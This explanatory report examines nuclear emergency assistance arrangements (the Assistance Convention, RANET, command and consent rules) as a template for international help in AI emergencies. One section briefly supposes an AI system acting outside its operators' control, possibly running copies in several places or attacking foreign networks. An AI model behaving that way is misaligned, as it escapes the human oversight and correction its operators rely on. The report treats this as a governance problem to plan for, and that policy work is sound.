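# Nuclear emergency assistance arrangements as a template for AI emergencies

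## What are nuclear emergency assistance arrangements, and why compare them with AI?

Nuclear emergency assistance arrangements are the rules and networks that let a country facing a radiation emergency get help from other countries. Their legal basis is the Assistance Convention of 1986, in full the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, which governments negotiated in the months after the Chernobyl disaster. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, passes requests for help to other states and can coordinate what they send. It also runs the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), in which states register teams and services they could offer abroad.

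Artificial intelligence seems to have no comparable arrangement. If a government needed help with an AI system that was running on computers in its territory, or attacking them from abroad, it would have to improvise. The nuclear arrangements have been in place for almost forty years, so they could help show what an AI version might need.

### What counts as a radiological emergency

The official category of nuclear emergency is much wider than the reactor accidents most people think of. The Assistance Convention doesn't define the term, so the definition comes from the IAEA's safety standards. Under the IAEA's *Arrangements for the Termination of a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency*, a nuclear or radiological emergency is one in which "there is, or is perceived to be, a hazard" from either of two causes. A Philippine law of 2025 uses the same wording, and the entry *nuclear emergency* in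 Philippine Energy Law Terms lists the two causes as the energy from a nuclear chain reaction or from the decay of its products, and radiation exposure.

A damaged reactor falls under the first cause. The second doesn't require a reactor, because hospitals also use strong radioactive sources to treat cancer, and engineering firms use them to look for cracks in welds. A source can be a metal capsule small enough to fit in a pocket. If someone loses it, or a thief sells the machine around it for scrap, people can handle it for days without knowing what it is, and the first official to learn of it may be a doctor examining unexplained burns.

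The words "perceived to be" also matter, because a rumour that somebody has stolen a radioactive source can empty a neighbourhood, and someone with the right detector must then establish that nothing is there. According to GreenFacts' summary, the IAEA's preparedness requirements apply equally whether the cause is a natural event, a human error, a mechanical failure or a "nuclear security event", the agency's term for theft, sabotage and similar acts.

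A state may lack the people and equipment to handle a nuclear emergency alone. According to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987), the president of the conference that adopted the Convention, a diplomat from Côte d'Ivoire named Manouan, told delegates that states had been driven to cooperate on nuclear safety by the resources and high professional skills it required and by the complexity and cost of the equipment. His point about nuclear safety in general is stronger for emergencies, because a country may need a specialist search team or a doctor with experience of radiation burns only once in thirty years, and it is hard to justify keeping either on the payroll.

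The Convention's membership gives a rough sense of how common this position is. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* lists 127 states as parties and marks 31 of them as having at least one nuclear power plant in operation. Some of the other 96, including Germany and Italy, ran plants in the past and still have specialists. Most never did, but they can still have hospitals with radiotherapy sources or lie downwind of another country's reactor. The drafters had such countries in mind. Under Article 7, a state deciding whether to help free of charge must take into account the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities.

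### From Chernobyl to the Assistance Convention

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. In mid-May the Austrian chancellor, Fred Sinowatz, proposed two international conventions to his parliament, one on early notification of accidents and one on assistance. On 21 May the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to convene a group of government experts. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, with ten international organisations also represented, and agreed the texts of both conventions by consensus. The states taking part included the United States and the Soviet Union, as well as Iran and Iraq, which were at war with each other.

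The texts then went to a special session of the IAEA's General Conference, the assembly of all its member states, from 24 to 26 September 1986. Both treaties had been written in under four weeks, and the Los Angeles Times (1986) fairly described them as "hurriedly drafted". According to a second Los Angeles Times (1986) report, 94 government delegations adopted both agreements by consensus, without a formal vote. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

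That was a modest claim, and some governments had wanted more. Austria's foreign minister, Peter Jankowitsch, welcomed the assistance treaty as a first step and asked for further work to strengthen it. He also wanted universal safety standards and ways of checking that states obeyed them. But the IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), which the Board sent to the session, reaffirmed that each country with nuclear activities is responsible for their safety. In line with this, the two conventions organise what happens after an accident and leave prevention to the state that owns the reactor.

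Each treaty was to take effect thirty days after three states had agreed to be bound by it. Three states agreed to the treaty on warnings on the first day, and it took effect on 27 October 1986, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The Assistance Convention took four months longer. Norway agreed to be bound when it signed on 26 September. The Soviet Union ratified in December, its Byelorussian and Ukrainian republics ratified on 26 January 1987, and the Convention took effect on 26 February 1987. Three of its first four parties were the country where the accident had happened and the two republics that had suffered most from it.

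### Who has joined

In June 2026 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency listed 131 parties. Four are international organisations: the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM), the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. The rest are states, including every major nuclear power.

Countries are still joining the convention, but more slowly than before. The IAEA's status list, *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (2023), showed 128 parties in November 2023. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident* lists three that have joined since then: Liberia (September 2024), Uzbekistan (July 2025) and Kyrgyzstan (September 2025).

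Some governments took many years to ratify after signing. A signature usually shows only that a state intends to join, and the state becomes bound when it ratifies. Canada signed in 1986 and ratified in 2002. Denmark ratified in 2008, Syria in 2018, and Zimbabwe in 2021, 35 years after signing. Six signatories have never ratified: Afghanistan, North Korea, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Holy See, Sierra Leone and Sudan. North Korea, however, declared on signing that it would apply both conventions provisionally because nuclear safety was urgent.

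The number of parties also needs careful reading, because joining commits a state to a procedure but not to sending anyone. Each party decides for itself whether it can meet a given request.

### Notification, assistance and inspection

The IAEA does several jobs that outsiders tend to confuse. Its founding statute, which took effect in 1957, gives it the main aim of making atomic energy contribute more, and sooner, to peace, health and prosperity (IAEA, 2022). Emergency work is one part of that. Three kinds of activity need to be distinguished here.

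*Notification* means warning others. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (the Notification Convention) places this duty on the state where the accident happens. Under the text that the experts agreed in August 1986, the duty applies only to an actual or likely release of radioactive material that has crossed, or may cross, a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety. The state must then immediately tell the countries at risk and the IAEA what happened, when and where, and follow up with details such as the quantity released and the weather forecast. A radioactive source stolen from a hospital would not normally trigger the duty if it never left the country, although states may report such events voluntarily.

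*Assistance* means sending help to a state that asks for it. Article 2 of the treaty, in the Centre for International Law's unofficial copy, *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (2019), allows a state to call for help "whether or not such accident or emergency originates within its territory". A country under a neighbour's radioactive cloud can therefore ask on the same terms as the neighbour. A state can also ask for help with an emergency that crosses no border, such as the stolen hospital source.

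The IAEA acts as a broker of assistance and has some resources of its own. When a state requests help, the IAEA must make available the resources it has set aside for emergencies and forward the request to states and organisations that may have what is missing. If the requesting state wishes, the agency also coordinates the international side of the response. It can provide resources for a first assessment, which is useful to a government that does not yet know what it is dealing with. Between emergencies, it helps states, on request, write emergency plans and legislation, train staff and design radiation monitoring programmes.

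The IAEA is famous for *inspection*, which works differently from emergency assistance. Inspectors check whether a state's account of its nuclear material is true, to prevent anyone from secretly diverting it to weapons. Iran is the current example. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, insisted in June on access to Iranian sites under an interim accord with the United States, days after an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to grant it. Inspectors would first check whether IAEA seals were intact and whether any material was missing. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the conflict, and Iran had not told the agency how much had survived or where it was.

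Iran has also been a party to the Assistance Convention since 2000. If a radioactive source went missing in Tehran tomorrow, the government could request help through the IAEA even while keeping the agency's inspectors out. A team that came in response would have no mandate to check the country's uranium, because the Convention gives the IAEA no power to inspect anything. Jankowitsch saw this gap in 1986, when he praised the agency's weapons monitoring and proposed extending it to safety standards at power plants, in addition to the two treaties under consideration.

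### The AI problem

In this comparison, an AI emergency is an event in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control or someone misuses it, causing or threatening serious harm that needs an urgent response. This working definition does not come from any treaty.

A state could face such an emergency as a host or as a victim. As a host, it would have the system running in a data centre on its territory, perhaps one that a foreign company owns and rents out to customers around the world. The government could order the building's power cut, but it might not know whether copies were running elsewhere, or which hospitals and banks depended on the same machines. As a victim, it would be harmed by a system running in another country. Its officials would see break-ins and failures in their own networks, but might not be able to tell that an AI system was behind them or where it was running.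 Either way, somebody has to find the system, isolate it and stop it, and a government may have nobody who can. After the AI incidents of 2026, this situation is no longer purely hypothetical. It is harder to say how many states are in this position than in the nuclear case, where one can at least count reactors.

The two situations resemble those that Article 2 of the Assistance Convention covers, an accident at home and one that arrives from abroad. This is the main reason the nuclear model seems worth studying. The resemblance is in the state's predicament, so it holds even if AI is not much like uranium.

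Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology rarely focus on emergency assistance. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and found that the IAEA is often cited as a model for an international AI body. The functions proponents want to copy are mostly regulatory: setting standards, promoting safe use, doing technical research and running safeguards. Hatz does not list emergency help to a state in trouble, though the list does include "facilitating cooperation", which could be stretched to cover it. The most closely related works in the review are studies of incident reporting and of liability for large accidents.

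The usual objections to an "IAEA for AI" concern that regulatory design. Critics in Hatz's survey point out that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material, and that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. On their face, these objections have little force against assistance, because a government that asks for help has good reason to show the helpers where the problem is. Other objections apply just as much to assistance. AI changes faster than institutions do. Private companies also lead its development, so the people who understand a failing system may not work for any government that could send them.

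Ding (2024), as Hatz summarises it, examined when the United States did and did not share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing simple technologies was manageable. Sharing more complex ones required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information to the other. Bringing in a foreign team to stop an AI system would probably require similar cooperation and trust, because the team would have access to the host's networks and, quite possibly, to a company's most valuable model.

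## How does a request for help become a team on the ground?

A few short articles of the Assistance Convention set the legal minimum. The IAEA's manual for RANET gives the practical detail, down to the forms and job titles. A state that registers a team agrees to follow the manual, although it is not a treaty.

### Asking and answering

Under Article 2(1) of the Convention, in the Centre for International Law's copy, a state that needs help can ask another party directly, ask other parties through the IAEA, or ask the IAEA itself or, where appropriate, other international organisations. The article doesn't rank these routes, so a government on good terms with a well-equipped neighbour can ask that neighbour directly. A state downwind of an accident in another country has the same choices.

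Article 2(2) says that the requesting state must specify the scope and type of help it needs and, where practicable, give the assisting party enough information to judge how much of that help it can supply. A government often won't know what it needs, particularly at the start, and in that case the two sides decide on the scope together. A health ministry that has six patients with strange burns and no idea where the source is can therefore make a valid request. This allowance is sensible because states with the least expertise would have the most trouble writing a precise request.

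Under Article 2(3), a state that receives a request must "promptly decide and notify" the requesting state whether it is in a position to help, and on what terms. The duty is only to answer, so a state that replies within the hour that its teams are busy has met it. The article doesn't require a reason for refusing or set a specific deadline. The duty still has some value, because a government that gets a quick refusal can ask someone else.

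Under Article 2(5), a state can also ask another to take in people for medical treatment or temporary relocation, so help doesn't always involve a team travelling to the scene. For a few badly irradiated patients this may be the better option, because flying them to a specialised hospital is easier than bringing its staff and equipment to them.

Article 2(6) requires the IAEA to help any of its member states find someone willing to assist, even if that state never joined the Convention. Such a state is still in a weaker position than a party, because parties owe a prompt answer only to a "requesting State Party". The standard request form has a box for whether the request falls under the Convention, and RANET can handle it either way.

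Article 4 requires each party to name the authorities and the contact point that may make requests, receive them and accept offers of assistance. These contact points, and one at the IAEA, must be available continuously so that someone reads a request whenever it arrives. The IAEA circulates the list of contacts and any changes to it. In RANET's terms, the office that answers the phone is the *National Warning Point*, and the body entitled to request or offer help is the *competent authority*, for instance a nuclear regulator. Naming them in advance saves time, because a government could otherwise spend hours working out which part of it is entitled to invite foreign help.

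Under Article 5, the IAEA also collects and shares information about the experts, equipment and materials that states could make available. It now does this through RANET.

### Secrecy, costs and borders

Article 6 requires both sides to protect any confidential information they receive through the assistance and to use it only for that assistance. The assisting party must also "make every effort to coordinate" with the requesting state before telling the public about its help, but the requesting state cannot veto the announcement.

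The RANET manual, *IAEA Response and Assistance Network* (IAEA, 2018), is stricter. Under its model plan for a mission, team members give no interviews before, during or after the mission unless the requesting state has agreed. All sides treat what they learn as classified until they jointly decide to release it. The final report goes only to the requesting state and its helpers unless they agree otherwise, and a public version needs their consent. The IAEA shows even the request only to states that have registered the relevant capability or that the requesting state has named.

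The secrecy has a fairly clear reason, since a government may decide not to ask for help if it expects foreign newspapers to report its missing caesium. The drawback is that outsiders, including governments that might one day need a team, can learn only what the parties choose to release about how missions went.

Article 7 allows an assisting party to help for free or to charge. When deciding whether to charge, the assisting party must consider the nature of the accident, where it originated, and the needs of poorer and non-nuclear countries. If it charges, the requesting state must pay for services and expenses promptly after receiving the bill, although the assisting party can waive or postpone payment at any time. The article doesn't set rates or cap the total, so a government could in theory accept help hastily and later receive a very large bill.

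RANET makes this less likely, because the requesting state sees the financial terms of each offer before accepting it. The IAEA may also pay the initial costs of mobilising and sending a mission, or repay states that have advanced the money. In the manual's worked example, three of the four assisting states charge nothing. The fourth wants full or partial repayment for any specialised hospital treatment, which is probably the item most likely to continue for months.

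Helpers may also have to cross third countries. Article 9 requires each party to "seek to facilitate" the transit of people and equipment if the two sides have properly notified it of their passage. This obligation is weak, but customs paperwork may be a bigger obstacle than a hostile neighbour. The IAEA encourages teams to get an *ATA Carnet*, a customs document accepted in 86 countries and territories. It lets a team bring in its detectors and generators without paying duty, as long as the equipment leaves within twelve months.

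### How RANET developed

The Convention took effect in 1987, but the IAEA didn't set up its first worldwide network of response teams until 2000. The Emergency Response Network (ERNET) was meant to provide qualified teams that would respond rapidly and, in principle, within their own region. The IAEA published the criteria that members had to meet.

ERNET seems to have had trouble attracting members. In June 2003 the national authorities responsible for the two conventions recommended a meeting on how to improve participation. That meeting, in March 2004, produced a new concept and a new manual. In July 2005 the authorities accepted these as resolving the "critical issues that had been hindering participation". The IAEA renamed the network RANET in the 2006 edition. In 2010 it rearranged the categories of help to make registration easier and added a description of the mission leader's duties.

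After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan didn't request assistance under the Convention, and nobody used RANET. The IAEA later reviewed the accident and identified areas where the network could improve, and a meeting of consultants in January 2012 suggested adding advice for operators on what to do at the damaged plant. RANET's 2013 edition added this as a new category of help, 27 years after Chernobyl, the accident that had led to the Convention.

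The 2018 edition added further capabilities, including the mapping of radiation measurements. It is still the edition on the IAEA's publication page for RANET.

### What a state registers

A state registers *national assistance capabilities*, which are specific things its people can do for another country. IAEA slides (2019) give a total of 46, in eight functional areas. The registration form in the manual has the following parts.

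| Functional area | Number of capabilities | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear installation assessment and advice | 8 | Reactor design, accident analysis, operating robots and other special equipment |
| Source search and recovery | 5 | Searching on foot, by vehicle, from the air or at sea |
| Radiation survey | 5 | Measuring radiation on the ground or from aircraft |
| Sampling and analysis | 6 | Collecting soil and water, handling evidence |
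| Radiological assessment and advice | 8 | Predicting where a plume will go, protecting public health |
| Decontamination | 2 | Advice and practical support |
| Medical support | 4 | Triage, emergency treatment, psychological support |
| Dose assessment | 8 | Estimating how much radiation a person has received |

For each capability, the manual briefly specifies the functions, expertise, equipment and expected results. These specifications help make national teams compatible before they meet, which is one purpose of RANET. If three countries send survey teams to the same town, for example, their measurements have to fit on one map.

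The state also chooses how it would deliver each capability. It can offer to send a *Field Assistance Team* to the requesting state or to provide *External Based Support* from home, for example through a hospital, a laboratory or a group that runs computer models. Many tasks need both. A field team may, for instance, draw a patient's blood and ship it to a laboratory abroad, which estimates the radiation dose from chromosome damage in the blood cells. Other laboratories can estimate a dose from teeth or fingernails, or from the buttons, jewellery and electronic chips that a person was carrying.

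Home-based support requires no visas or lodging, and a country with one good laboratory can contribute without maintaining a team to send abroad. But finding a lost radioactive source requires people on site, and someone competent still has to collect the samples.

To register a capability, the competent authority fills in a form and sends it to the IAEA through the foreign ministry or the country's mission there. The agency checks the capability against the specifications and either enters it in a database that other authorities can consult or explains in a letter why it was turned down. States must confirm or update their entries at least every two years. They can also register private companies' resources if the competent authority has certified them as suitable.

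Registered field teams have to be ready to leave. The manual's list for each member includes a valid passport, current vaccinations, medical clearance and a signed statement of willingness to respond. The team should be able to bring enough protective equipment for the first 72 hours and, where local infrastructure has collapsed, its own food and water for the same period. It may also need tents and electrical generators. The home state pays to keep all of this ready.

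It is less certain how thoroughly anyone checks these preparations. The IAEA can watch teams at exercises and on missions, and it can remove inadequate capabilities from the register. But a formal review happens only if the state offering the capability requests it and approves the reviewers. A registration is therefore largely a government's own account of what its people can do.

### Why most parties have not registered

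Article 2(4) of the Convention requires parties, within the limits of their capabilities, to identify the experts, equipment and materials they could make available and to notify the IAEA of these and the financial terms. According to ThePrint's *UAE joins International Atomic Energy Agency Response and Assistance Network*, a news agency report of March 2024, 43 countries had registered capabilities in RANET.

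At that time, 124 states were parties to the Convention, not counting the four international organisations. So at most about 35% of the states with the duty had registered in RANET. The true share could be a little lower, because RANET also accepts states outside the Convention.

Membership has grown slowly. The IAEA counted 35 parties in *EPR Insights edition 11*, a newsletter on emergency preparedness, then reported more than 40 countries in a February 2023 headline in *新闻*, its Chinese-language news list.

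Failure to comply with the treaty is probably less widespread than this suggests. The phrase "within the limits of their capabilities" excuses a state that has nothing to offer, and most parties have never run a nuclear power plant. This could explain much of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because a single suitable laboratory or a few doctors with the right experience would be enough for a state to register something.

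A state can also meet its obligation to notify the IAEA without registering in RANET. According to the manual, parties "may" meet the obligation by registering, which suggests that other ways of notifying the agency would also count. Some governments may prefer to rely on agreements with their neighbours, which the Convention encourages and RANET does not affect.

Governments also have little incentive to register. One that does must pay to maintain equipment, train staff and update procedures, but any party can request help whether or not it has registered anything. The early history of ERNET fits this explanation, since the IAEA had to redesign the whole scheme to get more states to take part. And the Convention creates no body to check whether a party has declared what it has, so a state that does nothing is unlikely to be challenged.

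How much the gap matters depends on how the 46 capabilities are distributed among states, which the headline figure doesn't show. One country might register most of them and another only one. A government looking for a radioactive source lost at sea needs to know how many states can search at sea, and whether any of them are free that week. Even then, registration doesn't oblige a state to send anyone, because its competent authority decides each time.

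### One request from start to finish

The manual illustrates the process through a worked example with invented states. In "State E", a sealed source of caesium-137 has ruptured in a town. Its activity is 40 terabecquerels, meaning 40 trillion of its atoms decay every second. The authorities have identified 75 residents who need immediate medical attention.

State E can send its request through the IAEA's protected emergency website, by fax or by telephone, in that order of preference. The form has space for what happened, what the government has done so far and who will coordinate the help. A grid below lists all 46 capabilities, with boxes for a field team and for home-based support. State E ticks boxes for 19 of them, including medical triage, source recovery and blood sample analysis. It also writes in a request for help with "public concerns and media attention".

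The manager on duty at the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna first checks that the emergency is nuclear or radiological. The manager then appoints an *Assistance Officer*, who searches the RANET database for states with the right capabilities. If no state has registered a needed capability, the officer can try countries that have shown it in an earlier emergency or exercise. If State E couldn't say what it needed, the officer could recommend sending a small *assessment mission* to find out and give immediate advice.

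The officer next alerts the National Warning Points of suitable states, and each state decides whether to make an offer. The offer form has the same grid as the request, so the two are easy to compare. "State C" names six people and lists their equipment. It expects them to be ready within 24 hours and can spare them for seven days. It sets no financial terms and asks only for transport from the airport.

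The Assistance Officer then discusses the offers with State E and the states that made them, to settle which help State E will accept. The operating rules contain no formula for choosing, but the parties can take into account special techniques and any existing agreements between the countries.

A state may accept only part of an offer, as the example shows. State C offered to search for and recover the source, but the final plan gives that job to teams from States A and B. State C's team does radiation surveys, sampling and medical triage, and brings an expert on contaminated food. Having one official match the offers to the request should prevent three countries from sending the same specialists while another needed specialist is missing. A government in the middle of a crisis also doesn't have to sort through the offers alone.

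The parties record their agreement in an *assistance action plan*. The Assistance Officer drafts it, and the requesting state, every assisting party and the IAEA sign it. The plan has sections on tasks, money, safety, secrecy, the team's legal privileges and how the mission ends. The example plan also names the 15 members of three field teams and the two institutes in "State D" that will help from home, and includes a dated work programme with 34 items.

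State E stays in overall charge of the help on its territory. It also agrees to provide hotels, local transport, interpreters, workrooms and internet access for free.

The manual's general instructions for these plans require much more of the requesting state than the Convention does. The state is to give the team "unfettered access to all persons, locations, facilities and information" that it needs to carry out the plan, whereas Article 3 of the Convention requires the state only to provide local facilities and services as far as it is able. Few governments would promise unfettered access to unknown foreigners in an unknown future emergency. They may be more willing when they know who is coming, from where and for how many days, which is perhaps the main advantage of agreeing the terms separately for each mission.

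The disadvantage is that officials have to negotiate while people are injured, though a ready-made template reduces the work. The IAEA doesn't require a plan for information or simple advice, so a hospital in State E could talk to a foreign specialist by phone before officials sign a plan.

If circumstances change, the parties must coordinate any amendment before putting it into effect. The mission leader writes a first report, normally within a week after the assistance ends, and the IAEA produces the final report within 60 days.

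### How fast the system is

The operating rules in the manual don't set a deadline for a team to leave home. Each offer contains an estimate instead, such as State C's 24 hours. The dates in the worked example give some idea of the pace that the IAEA has in mind:

- On 29 March, State E sends its request and the assisting states sign the plan.
- On 30 March, State E signs, and the plan takes effect the next day.
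- On 3 April, the teams reach the town, and they start work on 4 April.
- On 11 April, they leave. The laboratory results on the blood samples are due on 12 April.

In this invented case, the team arrives five days after the request, with every government agreeing at once and no problems in transit. A real mission could be faster if the parties were close neighbours, or much slower if one of them needed legal advice. Either way, local doctors and firefighters would handle the first days largely by themselves, perhaps with advice by telephone. According to the manual, RANET does not replace a state's own responsibility to prepare, and each country should develop response capabilities in proportion to the hazards it has.

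The IAEA and its member states test the procedure in exercises called ConvEx. In an assistance exercise described in the IAEA's newsletter, some countries played "Accident States" and asked for help with a hypothetical emergency. The Incident and Emergency Centre passed their requests to the other participants, whose authorities worked out whether and how they could offer help. The centre then drew up an action plan with both sides, and they signed it. Participants can also work with realistic data. The IAEA's slides show simulated maps of radiation levels, with caesium on the ground and in the air.

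An exercise of this kind can show whether the warning points answer and whether officials know who is allowed to sign. It is weaker evidence of how many countries would help in a real emergency, because a government risks nothing by offering a team it won't have to send.

Exercises have also exposed gaps in what the network can offer. After one in 2013 and a survey of RANET members in 2016, the IAEA concluded that the network needed new capabilities to provide the help that states might request, and it added them in the 2018 manual. A state can use the same procedure to ask for help that the manual still doesn't describe, but the Assistance Officer would then have no register to search.

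## Who decides whether help comes, and who directs it?

The RANET procedure begins with a request, which a government can choose not to send. A government that does ask for help keeps overall charge of what the foreign team does on its territory. The Assistance Convention covers both points in a few sentences, and most disputes about emergency assistance are about how broadly those provisions apply.

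### Starting and stopping

Under Article 2(1) of the Convention (Centre for International Law copy), a state that needs help "may call for" it. Nothing else in the Convention requires it to ask, no matter how serious the emergency is or how plainly the state can't cope. A government can also ask for less help than it needs. A hospital that wants a foreign team has to persuade the national authorities to request one.

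The duty to warn under the Notification Convention is stricter, but a state that has given the warning can still refuse its neighbours' help. The neighbours can request assistance for themselves, which may help them test milk or check children's thyroids, but it doesn't give anyone access to the reactor.

Leaving the choice to the government makes practical sense. A foreign team needs visas, transport, interpreters, security and access to the site. If it arrived against the government's wishes, it would have none of these and would probably achieve little. But this arrangement harms people who have no say in the decision, such as patients whose government would rather keep an accident quiet.

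Before the Convention, the IAEA had written non-binding guidelines on emergency assistance, which it circulated as INFCIRC/310. Two countries could copy the provisions into an agreement in advance or adopt them once an accident had happened. Under paragraph 1.4, using the guidelines does not require any state to request, accept, offer or provide assistance. The Convention has no such sentence, but its wording has almost the same effect. Its main addition is a duty to answer requests promptly.

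The guidelines recommended that a likely requesting state and a likely helper write a joint contingency plan, keep it up to date and consult each other about it periodically. The Convention only permits such arrangements. The weaker wording seems a loss, because a government that has already worked through the details with a neighbour can consent much faster when something goes wrong.

Under Article 11, either the requesting state or the assisting party may also "request the termination of assistance" at any time, in writing and after appropriate consultations. The parties must then consult again to arrange a proper conclusion. The more natural reading is that the other side couldn't refuse, because this second consultation is only about how to end the assistance, though the word "request" leaves some doubt.

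Under the IAEA's RANET manual, the requesting state may declare the assistance over at any time, and an assisting state may withdraw at any time. The manual also allows the IAEA to end a mission if unsafe or insecure conditions go uncorrected, or if the requesting state fails to comply with the assistance action plan. Article 11 does not mention this power. The power gives the agency some leverage over a government that promised access and then withheld it, although the only penalty is the loss of the help.

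The consultations matter more when a job can't safely be stopped partway through. A survey team can pack up its detectors in an afternoon, but a team that has taken half the shielding off a radioactive source can't safely leave, and neither can a doctor in the middle of treating someone. The guidelines had the same rule, whose stated purpose was to conclude operations in progress and help the team withdraw.

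### Who gives the orders

Under Article 3(a), the requesting state is responsible for "the overall direction, control, co-ordination and supervision" of the assistance within its territory. The assisting party should name a person to take charge of its own staff and equipment. That person keeps "immediate operational supervision" over them, in cooperation with the local authorities.

The Convention doesn't define any of these terms, so the exact limits of each person's authority are unclear. It probably lets the local authorities decide what the team does and the team leader decide how its members do it. For example, a local emergency commander can decide that the team should survey a school before a market, and only the local authorities can close a road or evacuate a street. The team leader decides which two people go into the school, what they wear and when they come out.

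The guidelines gave the team leader slightly more authority than the Convention does. Under the guidelines, the leader was to retain immediate authority and "operational control" over the team. The Convention replaced this with supervision and added that the assisting party should consult the requesting state before naming the leader. Both changes favour the requesting state, though it is hard to know how much they matter in practice. Under either text, the requesting state has overall charge and the foreign leader runs the foreign team.

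The guidelines also required the parties, unless they agreed otherwise, to use the assistance only for the purpose for which the state had requested it. The Convention left this rule out. Without such a rule, a government might redirect a helicopter full of detectors to an unrelated search. RANET deals with this by fixing the team's tasks in the action plan.

When several countries send teams, the host could face several foreign team leaders with different ideas. Under the RANET manual, these leaders therefore form a joint command with a representative of the IAEA. The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre nominates a mission leader to chair it before the teams leave, with the agreement of all the assisting parties. The host can then deal with one body, but the mission leader has to keep the host and the other team leaders content.

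All of Article 3 is a default that applies "unless otherwise agreed". Two neighbours could agree in advance on a joint command. A government whose ministries had stopped working could ask another state or the IAEA to run the foreign side of the response. The default matters most when nobody has had time to negotiate, and it leaves authority with the state where the response takes place.

The host's authority comes with duties. Under Article 3(b), it must protect the team, its equipment and its materials. Under Article 3(c), the equipment still belongs to whoever provided it, and the parties must ensure its return.

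The arrangement reverses when the people needing help travel instead of the helpers. Under Article 3(d), a state that treats evacuated patients, or shelters people who have had to leave home, coordinates that help within its own territory. This makes sense, since a health ministry can't direct doctors in another country's hospital. But the requesting state loses much of its control over what happens to its citizens once they leave. If it wants daily reports on them, or a say in when they return, it has to get this into the agreement.

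Article 3 is less clear about who directs experts who help from their own country in other ways. Suppose a laboratory in France estimates radiation doses from blood that a team has collected in Peru. Peru directs the assistance "within its territory", which does not include the laboratory. Article 3(d) doesn't cover the laboratory either, because it concerns only medical treatment and relocation. The Convention seems to have no default rule for who directs this work. Under RANET, the action plan names a leader for each group that helps from its own country. The lack of a default matters little for analysing blood samples, but it would matter much more for remote work on computers.

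### An order that the team leader thinks is unsafe

An invented case shows how the division works when the two sides disagree. A thief has broken open a caesium source in a scrapyard, and fragments are lying in a shed. Heavy rain is forecast, so the provincial commander orders the foreign team to collect the fragments tonight, before water carries caesium into the river. The team leader thinks the shed roof may fall in and wants to wait for daylight and a remotely operated robot.

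Both the commander and the team leader have a reasonable case. The commander is responsible for a town that gets its drinking water from the river, and under Article 3(a) can decide that the fragments are the most urgent problem and that all other work should stop. But the order also covers who enters which building and when, which looks like the immediate supervision that the Convention leaves to the team leader. The Convention doesn't rank the two, and requires only that the leader cooperate with the authorities.

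The Assistance Convention has a procedure for disputes, but it can take too long to help during an emergency. Under Article 13, the states first negotiate. If they haven't settled the matter within a year, either can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them has opted out of that procedure.

The RANET manual makes the leader responsible for the team's safety and says that operations in conditions that are unsafe, or possibly unsafe, "will not be conducted". The leader must then go back to the authorities and look for an acceptable way to do the job. So the team stays out of the shed tonight. It might help local workers cover the roof and dig a channel to divert the water, then send in the robot in the morning.

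Taken literally, a ban on anything "possibly unsafe" would rule out almost all work with a broken radioactive source. Under the manual, teams should follow procedures that at least meet the IAEA's safety standards and the UN's security guidance, which allow controlled risks. The leader still has to judge whether working on a particular roof on a particular night is an acceptable risk. A commander who suspects the foreign team is being too cautious has no quick way to prove it.

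The leader also has authority only over the team. If the commander sends local firefighters into the shed instead, the leader can warn them but can't order them out. Under Article 8(7), foreign personnel with legal privileges must respect the host's laws and stay out of its domestic affairs. This could be awkward for the leader if the country's emergency law made it an offence to disobey the commander. Whether a local court could then try the leader depends on the immunities the host has granted.

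If they can't agree, either government can end the mission, and so can the IAEA if it finds that the unsafe conditions persist. The host's power to direct the team therefore works better as a veto than as a power of command. The commander can keep the team away from the shed, move it to the school or send it home, but can't make it enter the shed.

### When a government can't cope and doesn't ask

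The Convention is of little use when a government needs help but doesn't ask for it. Japan made no request under the Convention in 2011, but the lack of a request doesn't prove neglect, because a state may have enough resources of its own or prefer other channels. Some governments, though, may stay silent to avoid embarrassment, and the Convention doesn't require them to explain why.

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016) would change this. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts that drafts texts that states may turn into treaties. The draft articles cover both natural and human-made disasters, but only those that cause widespread loss of life, great suffering, mass displacement or large-scale damage, and that seriously disrupt the functioning of society. Another Chernobyl would meet this test, but an accident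 in which a stolen radioactive source burned six people almost certainly would not, although their government could ask for help under the Assistance Convention.

Much like the nuclear rules, draft article 10 gives the affected state the primary role in directing, controlling, coordinating and supervising relief on its territory. The Commission cites Article 3(a) of the Assistance Convention as an example of this formula. It chose the word "role" over "responsibility" because a state with few resources might prefer to do less of the directing itself. But the article also gives the state a duty to protect people and provide relief, and the Commission derives both this duty and the state's authority from sovereignty.

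Draft article 11 follows from that duty. The state must seek assistance from other states, the United Nations or other suitable helpers to the extent that a disaster "manifestly exceeds its national response capacity". The phrase "to the extent" limits this requirement to what the state cannot do itself. A country that could evacuate a city but had nobody who could treat severe radiation injuries would have to seek help only with the injuries.

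The Commission derives the duty to seek outside help largely from human rights law. If a state must protect the right to life and can do so only with outside help, it has to seek that help. The Commission also cites the UN committee that monitors economic and social rights, which says that a government claiming it lacks the means to feed people must show that it tried and failed to get international support. Extending this reasoning from food to disasters in general is plausible, but many governments have not accepted it.

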